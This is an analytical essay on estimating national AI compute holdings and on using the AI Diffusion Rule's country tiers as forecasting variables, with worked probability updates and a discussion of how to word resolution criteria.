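Customs records from trading partners can conflict badly, which limits their use for locating chips. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

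Carnegie's model, built by Phillips-Robins and colleagues, estimates how much a hypothetical 100-megawatt AI data centre would be worth to its owner in each of ten countries. It does not count the compute each country has, though people could easily think it does. The inputs include the costs of equipment, construction and electricity, taxes, expected revenue over twelve years, and the time from approval to first operation. The model combines these into a single value, in which early income counts for more than late income.

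A one-year delay reduced the value of an American data centre worth about $10 billion by $543 million, more than any cost change tested. Doubling the price of electricity reduced it by $441 million. A project takes an estimated 22 months in the UAE, 24 in the United States and 42 in Germany, and the ranking of countries largely follows those times.

Phillips-Robins and colleagues call their conclusions tentative, because companies keep much of the relevant information private and announced schedules often slip. The results are also sensitive to events, with the UAE falling from first in the main scenario to sixth in one where a long war with Iran delayed construction and raised insurance costs. Only two of the ten countries, India and the UAE, had been in Tier 2. The model can help an analyst judge where companies will want to build next, but the paper relies on Epoch AI's data for the chips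 already in each country.

### Where the 75% and 15% figures come from

According to the most familiar national figures, the United States has 75% of the world's AI compute, China has 15% and the European Union has about 5%. The US and Chinese figures come from *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), for which Pilz, Sanders and colleagues searched company announcements, news reports and existing lists for large AI clusters. They added up the performance of the clusters they found in each country as of March 2025. These two figures therefore measure the compute located in each country, and Pilz and colleagues warned that a cluster's location does not necessarily determine who uses it.

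"Trends in AI Supercomputers" estimates that its dataset covers only 10 to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. It considers the split between countries broadly representative, but this assumes that Chinese clusters were about as likely to be found as American ones. If they were half as likely to be found, the true split would be about 65% American and 26% Chinese. If they were twice as likely, it would be about 81% and 8%.

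Pilz and colleagues left out any system with less than 1% of the performance of the world's leading one. In March 2025 the leading system had 200,000 chips, so a new system needed about 2,000 H100s to be included. The AI Diffusion Rule's small-order exception allowed each buyer about 1,700 a year, so a Tier 2 country could have had dozens of buyers at that limit and still have appeared in the data with no compute.

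Pilz and colleagues' headline findings cover only the United States and China. Later writers added the EU figure, which Phillips-Robins and colleagues put at less than 5%. Science|Business' *State of AI 2025* repeats a report, credited to the same study, that the United States had 17 times the EU's capacity and nine times China's. If the American share was 75%, those ratios imply 4.4% for the EU, which fits the usual figure, but 8.3% for China, which doesn't match the figure usually given for it.

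People who reuse the underlying data can make much larger errors. TRG Datacenters' *The World's Top AI Superpowers in 2025* credits the United States with 39.7 million H100-equivalents, about twice as many as the large chip designers had sold worldwide by the end of 2025. Double counting is one likely cause. According to Epoch AI's *GPU Clusters Documentation*, the database gets a new entry when an owner substantially upgrades a cluster, so adding up all the entries counts some chips more than once. Including planned clusters may also have inflated the total.

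The split is also old. Phillips-Robins and colleagues still used it in June 2026, correctly dating it to 2025. But Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia shipped almost three times as much computing power in 2025 as in 2024, so companies received much of today's stock after Pilz and colleagues had finished counting.

### The latest figures

By the end of 2025, the large chip designers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s. The table uses that total to convert between H100 equivalents and shares, except in the rows for known clusters.

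| Country or group | Measure | H100-equivalents | Share of world | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Located | Not estimated | 75% of known clusters | March 2025 | Pilz and colleagues |
| China | Located | Not estimated | 15% of known clusters | March 2025 | Pilz and colleagues |
| China | Located | 1.8 million | 9% | About end of 2025 | ChinaTalk |
| China | Used | 2.8 million | 14% | About end of 2025 | ChinaTalk |
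| Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle | Owned | 14.2 million | 71% | End of 2025 | Epoch AI |
| Google alone | Owned | 5 million | 25% | End of 2025 | Epoch AI |
| Five leading American AI developers | Used | 6.1 million | 31% | End of 2025 | Epoch AI |

The American share of located compute (75%) is close to the share that five American companies own (71%). The two figures come from different data, and their similarity doesn't show that American companies keep nearly all their chips in the United States.

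The last row is the sum of Epoch AI's estimates for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta's AI laboratory and SpaceXAI. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the compute they use, so most of it also appears in the ownership rows.

China's two totals differ by the one million H100-equivalents that ChinaTalk thinks Chinese companies rent abroad. This rented compute is the least certain part of its estimate, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. ChinaTalk also assumed that 452,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled into China. Using Epoch AI's separate estimate of 660,000 instead would raise the compute located in China to about 2 million H100-equivalents.

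ChinaTalk published a second estimate, based on the compute that Chinese companies would need to train their models and serve their users. It also came to about 2.8 million, but this agreement provides only limited support for the figure, because the second estimate's author described it as the less precise of the two and said it involved much more guessing.

The Carnegie Endowment reports that Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their latest language models in Southeast Asian data centres, so any estimate of what Chinese developers can build should include the rented chips. ChinaTalk doubted that Chinese companies could use these chips for large training runs, because of the delay in sending data over long distances.

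### Whether the allocation would have held countries back

The country allocation of 790 million TPP, or about 50,000 H100s, was 0.25% of the chips sold worldwide by the end of 2025, measured in H100-equivalents. It was a slightly larger share of the chips in operation, at 0.3 to 0.4%. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15% of the operating stock, which implies a total of roughly 11 to 17 million H100-equivalents. The allocation would have been a smaller share for a country that bought only Nvidia's GB300s. That country could have bought 13,200 of them, and Epoch AI counts chips of that generation as about 2.5 H100s each, which gives 33,000 H100-equivalents, or 0.17% of the chips sold.

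These are small shares for one country, but Glueck counted 143 Tier 2 countries. Their allocations together came to more than 7 million H100s, over a third of the world's stock. Most of those countries had no prospect of using their allocations, and they could not transfer the unused part to Malaysia.

No source gives a reliable count of the chips in each Tier 2 country. Plans, approvals and power figures offer a rough comparison for four of them. The table converts GB300s to H100-equivalents by 8-bit speed, as Epoch AI does, but compares them with the allocation by TPP, the unit in which BIS set it:

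| Country | Evidence | Measure | H100-equivalents | Multiple of the allocation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysia | 628 megawatts that CSIS expected ByteDance to lease by 2027 | Located, planned | Up to 450,000 | 9 |
| UAE | 35,000 GB300s approved for G42 in November 2025 | Owned, approved | 87,500 | 2.7 |
| Saudi Arabia | 35,000 GB300s approved for Humain in November 2025 | Owned, approved | 87,500 | 2.7 |
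| India | One 100-megawatt data centre in Mumbai | Located, upper limit for the site | Up to 86,000 | 1.7 |

The Indian figure is the least reliable. Phillips-Robins and colleagues mention the Mumbai site as an example of slow construction, and it would hold that much AI compute only if the operator filled it with AI chips as efficient as those in Abilene. Still, the figure shows how little electricity a country would need to exceed the allocation.

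All four figures are above the allocation, but validated status would have changed the outcome in each country. G42 and Humain could have applied for national status. The schedule for national users also measured chips by TPP, and by that measure 35,000 GB300s equal about 133,000 H100s. The schedule allowed 100,000 H100s at the end of 2025 and 170,000 by the second quarter of 2026, so either company could have installed its approved chips within about six months of approval. Delivery and installation take months anyway, so the schedule might hardly have delayed them.

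In Malaysia, the limits on American companies, which can be estimated from Epoch AI's ownership figures, would have mattered more than the country allocation. Google had 5 million H100-equivalents worldwide and could have placed 7% of them, or 350,000, in Malaysia. The five largest American owners together could have placed about a million there, 20 times the country allocation. Oracle's limit would have been much lower than Google's, so ByteDance might have had to spread its leases among several providers.

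The allocation would have been too high to constrain many other countries. Phillips-Robins and colleagues found no major publicly known AI clusters in Australia, Italy or South Korea, which are rich countries that the rule had left uncapped in Tier 1. Most Tier 2 countries are smaller or poorer than those three, and few of them would probably have reached 50,000 H100s by 2027 under any rule.

The buyers most likely to hit the cap were therefore local companies in countries with a busy data-centre industry. A Malaysian cloud company without validated status would have had to share 50,000 H100s with every other such buyer in the country, even if American companies had installed hundreds of thousands in Johor.

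## Using the tiers as variables in a forecast

Anyone forecasting how much compute Malaysia will have at the end of 2027 has to assume something about US export policy. A convenient way to state that assumption is to label the country "Tier 2", using the AI Diffusion Rule's tiers. For this to work, the tiers have to meet the same requirements as any forecast variable. Categories should cover every case exactly once, and any quantity needs a unit. The variable also needs a date, because its value may change, and a source that settles the outcome, so that people who disagreed beforehand can agree afterwards on who was right.

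Every country was in exactly one tier, because Tier 2 included all countries not listed in Tier 1 or Tier 3. Companies are harder to place. Patel and colleagues gave the example of Volvo, a Swedish carmaker whose majority owner, Geely, is Chinese. A Volvo data centre in Gothenburg would be in Tier 1 by location, but they expected BIS to treat the company as a Chinese buyer. A list of data centres therefore needs separate columns for the site's tier and the buyer's tier.

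The tier numbers rank countries by access but have no unit, so averaging them makes no sense. A region with one Tier 1 country and one Tier 3 country is nothing like a Tier 2 country. The country allocation is measured in total processing performance (TPP), but it limited only what BIS would license to ordinary buyers.

The countries in a tier can change from year to year. Cambodia, for instance, would have moved from Tier 3 to Tier 2 in 2026, so "compute in Tier 2 countries at the end of 2027" could include Cambodia or not, depending on which year's list the forecaster had in mind.

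The regulations are the definitive source for which tier a country was in. Secondary sources are less reliable. Patel and colleagues counted 23 arms-embargoed countries, while Perkins Coie named 22. There is no definitive source for the amounts of compute, because BIS never updated its dashboard after the day it published the rule.

### Four variables in one label

Even a perfectly defined tier combines several things a forecaster may need to separate: whether US law lets buyers import chips, how much compute is in the country, whether domestic companies control that compute, and which AI models people there can use. Malaysia would rate higher on some of these than on others.

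| Variable | Malaysia |
|---|---|
| Legal permission | Tier 2 in January 2025; no enforced cap after May 2025; since November 2026, a licence for most buyers without a US headquarters or parent |
| Compute present | High and growing: Patel and colleagues tracked about 3 gigawatts of data-centre capacity being built over a few years |
| Domestic control | Low at the Johor cluster, where an American company owns the chips and a Chinese one uses them |
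| Access to models | American and Chinese models over the internet, apart from a gap in June 2026 |

South Korea was in Tier 1, but Phillips-Robins and colleagues found no major publicly known AI cluster operating there. A statistical model that used a country's tier to predict its compute would have ranked South Korea above Malaysia.

Access to models has the weakest connection to the tiers. According to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, the June 2026 order on Anthropic's models covered all foreign nationals, so Canadians lost access along with Malaysians. The government soon withdrew the order, and Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) called its approach volatile. Chinese models were available to anyone who could reach a model-routing service such as OpenRouter. Lawfare, a publication on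 national-security law, put Chinese open-weight models at roughly 61% of usage among the top models on OpenRouter in 2026, compared with less than 2% of all traffic in late 2024.

A forecaster could replace the tiers with categories based on the chips each country hosts. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes a scheme that divides the world into a "Compute North" with chips for training models, a "Compute South" with chips for running them, and a "Compute Desert" with neither. This would describe the compute in Malaysia better than "Tier 2" does, but it would still count the Johor chips as Malaysian without showing who decides what they run.

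### A worked example

A forecaster can use the rule by estimating a country's compute under each possible US policy and weighting each estimate by that policy's probability. The country and probabilities in the example below are invented.

Suppose companies would install the equivalent of 800,000 H100s in a Tier 2 country by 31 December 2027 without licence requirements. At the density Epoch AI estimates for OpenAI's Abilene site, that is about 930 megawatts, less than a third of the capacity Patel and colleagues were tracking in Malaysia. Suppose also that the country has one company with national validated status and none with universal status. The rule's ceiling is then 400,000, made up of the country's allocation of 50,000, 320,000 for the validated company, and 30,000 from small orders and older chips.

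The forecaster considers three policies:

- **Caps enforced.** The country gets whichever is smaller, demand or the ceiling. Here that is the ceiling, 400,000.
- **No caps.** The country gets what companies want to install, 800,000.
- **Case-by-case licences.** Officials approve most orders but refuse some of the largest, which leaves 600,000.

In January 2025, the forecaster gives these policies probabilities of 50%, 20% and 30%. The expected compute is each outcome multiplied by its probability, added together:

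0.5 × 400,000 + 0.2 × 800,000 + 0.3 × 600,000 = 540,000

On 13 May, Commerce announces that it will rescind the rule and stop enforcing it. To update, the forecaster estimates how likely that announcement would have been given each policy that could eventually be in force, say 6% for enforced caps, 60% for no caps and 50% for case-by-case licences. Multiplying each policy's starting probability by the matching figure gives 0.03, 0.12 and 0.15. Dividing each result by their total, 0.30, gives new probabilities of 10%, 40% and 50%.

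| Policy | Compute at end of 2027 (H100-equivalents) | Probability in January 2025 | Chance of the announcement | Probability after 13 May |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caps enforced | 400,000 | 50% | 6% | 10% |
| No caps | 800,000 | 20% | 60% | 40% |
| Case-by-case licences | 600,000 | 30% | 50% | 50% |
| **Expected compute** | | **540,000** | | **660,000** |

The news raises the forecast from 540,000 to 660,000, or about 22%. Both figures are averages that none of the three policies would produce, so the change between them understates how much the forecaster has learned. The chance that the country passes 500,000 rises from 50% to 90%.

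Forecasters should have made part of this update before 13 May. Axios' *Trump to scrap Biden's "AI diffusion rule" Thursday in win for chipmakers* (2025) reported the decision on 7 May and said the administration was working on a new control scheme. The next day, the Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) discussed what should replace the rule. A forecaster who had cut the probability of caps to 20% by then should have started from 20% on 13 May. It would be a mistake either to go back to 50% and apply the full update or to apply the full update to 20%.

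#### When the news points the other way

The result depends heavily on the ceiling, which depends on how many companies BIS would have approved. If BIS had approved two more national users, the ceiling would have been 1,040,000, which is above demand, so the country would have had 800,000 under the caps too. The announcement would then have lowered the forecast from 740,000 to 700,000, because it made case-by-case licensing more likely, and that would then have been the strictest of the three policies.

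A forecaster can also misread the cap. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) described the allocation as 50,000 chips per year, but the 50,000 chips covered all three years together. In the original example, that reading would have added 100,000 chips to the ceiling and 50,000 to the January forecast.

#### When policy does not matter

If demand is only 30,000, it is below the country allocation, so the caps have no effect even if BIS approves no validated users. There are also no very large orders to refuse. The country gets 30,000 under all three policies, so the forecast is 30,000 both before and after 13 May.

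Most Tier 2 countries were probably in this position, so a forecaster would learn more about them from electricity supply and local customers than from news about the rule.

Licensing could still affect a low-demand country if officials refused orders from small buyers. If they refused a quarter of all orders under the case-by-case policy, compute there would be 22,500. The forecast would start at 27,750 and fall to 26,250 after the announcement. The 2025 rule had an exception for small buyers, so a replacement without one could be worse for them.

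In five countries, the US licence requirement now depends on whether the buyer is American, a distinction the example's three categories do not cover. A forecaster starting today should split demand by where the buyer is headquartered before assigning probabilities. The forecast should also allow for more countries being added to the list, which the Commerce Secretary can do under the Bureau of Industry and Security's November 2026 rule.

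### Forecasts people made about the rule

Few published forecasts used the tiers, and most of those cannot be scored, because they described what would happen if BIS enforced the rule.

The most detailed forecast came from Patel and colleagues two days after BIS issued the rule. They estimated that purchases of AI chips would directly drive more than 5 gigawatts of data-centre capacity in Tier 2 countries by 2027. They did not think the rule put all of this capacity at risk, and they expected worldwide chip shipments to hold up reasonably well because companies would build more in Tier 1 countries or leave sites abroad to the big American cloud companies. The shipment prediction was never tested. The 5-gigawatt estimate can be checked at the end of 2027 if someone keeps the old list of Tier 2 countries.

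Two of their other expectations depended less on enforcement. They thought governments would lobby the White House to reduce the uncertainty, with the Middle East "a strong force", and the Gulf agreements of May 2025 fit that well. They also doubted that Western demand would make up for the chips Nvidia could no longer sell to China, because the price of using H100s was falling sharply. That doubt looks badly wrong, given how much Nvidia's shipments grew in 2025.

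Forecasts about the rule's survival were soon out of date. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* said in February 2025 that the controls "seem to have survived into the Trump era", about three months before Commerce abandoned them. It also warned that the controls might become useless if demand for chips fell and chips became plentiful, which did not happen.

Two forecasting platforms, Manifold and the RAND Forecasting Initiative, ran questions on closely related events. Manifold users bet play money, while the RAND Forecasting Initiative combines its participants' estimates into a crowd forecast.

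| Question | Earlier forecast of "yes" | Last known forecast of "yes" | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manifold: would Trump broadly maintain the controls through July 2025? | 66% (undated) | 3% | No |
| RAND: would new or expanded US controls on AI chips, cloud access or model weights take effect between May and December 2025? | 55% (9 May 2025) | 5% | No |

The 66% comes from an early snapshot of Manifold's *Will Trump broadly maintain the January 2025 AI diffusion export controls?*, taken when only six people had traded. A later snapshot shows 3%. For the other question, a participant's *Forecasted Questions* page on the RAND Forecasting Initiative site shows a consensus of 10% in December 2025, down 45 points since 9 May.

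The Brier score, a common way to grade such forecasts, is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 for yes and 0 for no. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% gets 0.25. The earlier forecasts score 0.44 and 0.30, both worse than always answering 50%, and the last ones score almost zero. Two questions are far too few to judge either platform. The improvement is also less impressive than it looks, because the last forecasts were easier to make once most of the period in each question had passed.

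RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the United States implement new or expanded export controls* counted only restrictions that went beyond those of January 2025 and applied to more than one country or company, so it was not a forecast of whether the rule would survive. On 9 May, two days after the Axios report, the crowd probably thought a replacement rule was slightly more likely than not to arrive that year, but it took until November 2026.

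Scenario writers mostly ignored the tiers. Anthropic published two scenarios for 2028 that center on the contest between the United States and China and the chip controls on China. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a memo based on a workshop in June 2026, contrasts a future in which a few frontier developers pull far ahead with one in which open models remain good enough for most purposes. A country's legal access to American technology would matter much more in the first future. The memo calls the question of which future will occur a central uncertainty for national strategies.

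*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) comes closer to using the rule, though not its tiers. It cites the rule and forecasts how many models will exceed training-compute thresholds up to 2028. Researchers can still check this kind of forecast now that BIS has deleted the weight control, because developers still train models that can be counted against the thresholds.

### What counts as rescinding the rule

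In March 2025, a forecaster might reasonably have asked, "Will the AI Diffusion Rule be rescinded by the end of 2025?" People who agreed on every fact could still have answered it differently on 31 December, even though the question has a date and seems to have only two possible answers.

| Meaning of "rescinded" | By the end of 2025 | By 1 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce announced that it would rescind the rule | Yes | Yes |
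| BIS told its staff not to enforce it | Yes | Yes |
| BIS removed the worldwide licence requirement from the regulations | No | Yes |
| BIS removed everything the rule had added | No | No |

The last row matches BIS's plans. According to the government's spring 2025 regulatory agenda, BIS intended to rescind "portions" of the rule (Chemical Facility Security News, *BIS Sends AI Action Plan Final Rule to OMB*, 2026). In November 2026, BIS kept the manufacturing exception and the wider foreign direct product rule, as Morrison Foerster noted.

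The web version of the press release said that Commerce had "announced" a rescission, while the linked PDF said it had "initiated" one. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), which answers Senator Warren's question about the press release, notes the difference.

GAO split the press release into two actions. It found that the planned rescission was not final, because Commerce still had to issue a new regulation, and until it did so the AI Diffusion Rule "remains legally in effect". It found that the order not to enforce the rule was final. Commerce argued that it had only told the public how it would use its discretion. GAO replied that the order applied to everyone the rule covered, suspended their obligations in practice and was not a draft or a step in any consultation. GAO therefore concluded that the order was itself a rule under the Congressional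 Review Act and that Commerce should have sent it to Congress.

This decision came out in May 2026, too late for a person settling the March question in December 2025. The secondary sources available then were unreliable on this point. Freshfields' *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), a law firm's note from June, treated the rule as already rescinded, and AGORA's archive labelled it "now defunct". But Miller & Chevalier told clients in 2026 that BIS had yet to rescind it formally. The distinction mattered to exporters because, as Pillsbury warned in May 2026, the government has five years to bring a case over an export violation, so a company that had relied on the press release still carried some risk.

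Forecasting platforms have treated unenforced rules in opposite ways. On Manifold, the question's creator resolved it as no in August 2025, reasoning that BIS had rescinded the rule in May and had not replaced it with anything similar. The rule was still in the regulations at the time. In another comment, a user argued that "literally not enforcing them at all" would count, whatever the administration planned to do next. This was a fair reading because the question's terms mentioned enforcement. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the United States government implement new or expanded export controls* (2025), a later question covering November 2025 to July 2026, counted a control as implemented once its effective date arrived, even if enforcement came later. By that convention, the AI Diffusion Rule was implemented in January 2025, although BIS never enforced it.

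The later RAND question is much more precise than the March one. It required a legally enforceable control, excluded guidance, and listed the official documents that could prove the outcome. But it also required the control to apply to more than one company, so the June 2026 order on Anthropic's models would apparently not have counted, even though it was the most dramatic restriction on frontier AI in those months.

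#### A better question

A forecaster who cares about the law could write:

> Will a rule published in the Federal Register and effective by 31 December 2025 remove from the Code of Federal Regulations both the worldwide licence requirement for advanced chips and the allocation of 790 million TPP per country? BIS added both provisions on 15 January 2025 (90 FR 4544). The answer depends on the Federal Register text, not on press releases, guidance or orders not to enforce the provisions. The answer is no if only one provision is removed, or if a court strikes both down but BIS does not remove them.

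The answer for 2025 is no. With the date changed to 31 December 2026, it is yes.

Someone who cares whether BIS enforces the provisions in practice needs a separate question: "On 31 December 2025, will a public instruction from BIS not to enforce those two provisions be in effect?" The answer is yes. A reader with both answers would know that the rule was still law but that BIS was not enforcing it, which they could not learn from a question about rescission alone.

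A forecaster interested in the number of chips needs a third question, with its own source. Nobody publishes a reliable count of chips for each Tier 2 country, so it might be better to ask about the power capacity listed for named data centres in a specific public database on a set date.

Writing the legal question this way also makes useful evidence easier to find. A forecaster could have followed the regulatory agenda and the White House office that reviews regulations before publication. On 26 February 2026, that office announced that it had received a final rule from BIS under a new title, "AI Action Plan Implementation", in the rulemaking that had produced the AI Diffusion Rule. BIS took almost nine more months to remove the rule, though many forecasters would have taken the announcement as a sign that removal was weeks away.

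### Whether to use legal tiers at all

The tiers are useful as variables because they were public and covered every country. The rule also attached published numbers and dates to them, which is rare in foreign policy. Labels such as "close ally" or "trusted partner" would be far harder to apply consistently, as the attempts to explain the list of 18 countries showed. A legal category also affects behavior while it is in force, because an exporter's lawyer will act on it whether or not it reflects the real risk.

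Politics can change the categories quickly, however. Commerce gave up the tiers four months after BIS issued them, during a forecast period that was supposed to run to 2027. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) points out that the rescission left the legal authority in place, so a later administration could issue a similar rule without a new law from Congress. A forecast for 2030 should give some probability to such a rule.

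A threshold's effect can also change over time while the tier label stays the same. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026) argues that controls on dangerous AI capabilities can weaken even when policy does not change. A chip cap would weaken in the same way if buyers found other sources of computing power or learned to do more with less. A forecaster who entered "Tier 2" for every year from 2025 to 2027 would miss any such change.

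Commey's model of substitutes suggests using the time a buyer would take to find an adequate alternative as a variable. If the buyer has several independent ways to find one, their yearly rates add up, and the average wait in years is one divided by the total. Suppose a Malaysian cloud company that cannot buy Nvidia chips has yearly rates of 0.5 for renting chips abroad, 0.3 for getting a licence and 0.2 for buying from Huawei. The total is 1.0, so the average wait is a year. If Huawei stops exporting, the total falls to 0.8 and the average wait rises to 15 months, although the company's legal position is unchanged.

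This variable is closer to what most forecasters want to know, but it would be very hard to settle. No public source records when companies find substitutes, and the rates in the example are guesses. Whether a substitute is "adequate" also depends on its purpose. Commey notes that a substitute might be good enough for finding software flaws but not for carrying out an intrusion. A Huawei cluster might be good enough to run a model but not to train one.

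The tiers are therefore useful for questions about the law but predict compute and AI use poorly. Forecasting the chips directly works better for compute, with export policy treated as one uncertain influence, as in the worked example. The rule's unit, TPP, has been more durable than the tiers, which BIS abolished in November 2026, and BIS used it again for the new limit on remote access.

An old list of tiers can still be useful if the forecaster fixes its date. The group "countries that were in Tier 2 on 15 January 2025" will always include Malaysia and exclude Cambodia, whatever BIS does next. Researchers could use it to check Patel and colleagues' 5-gigawatt forecast at the end of 2027, or to compare how quickly compute grew in countries the rule would have capped and those it would have exempted. Faster growth in the countries that would have been capped would not prove that the caps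 would have slowed it, because many of the chips could have arrived through validated users anyway.
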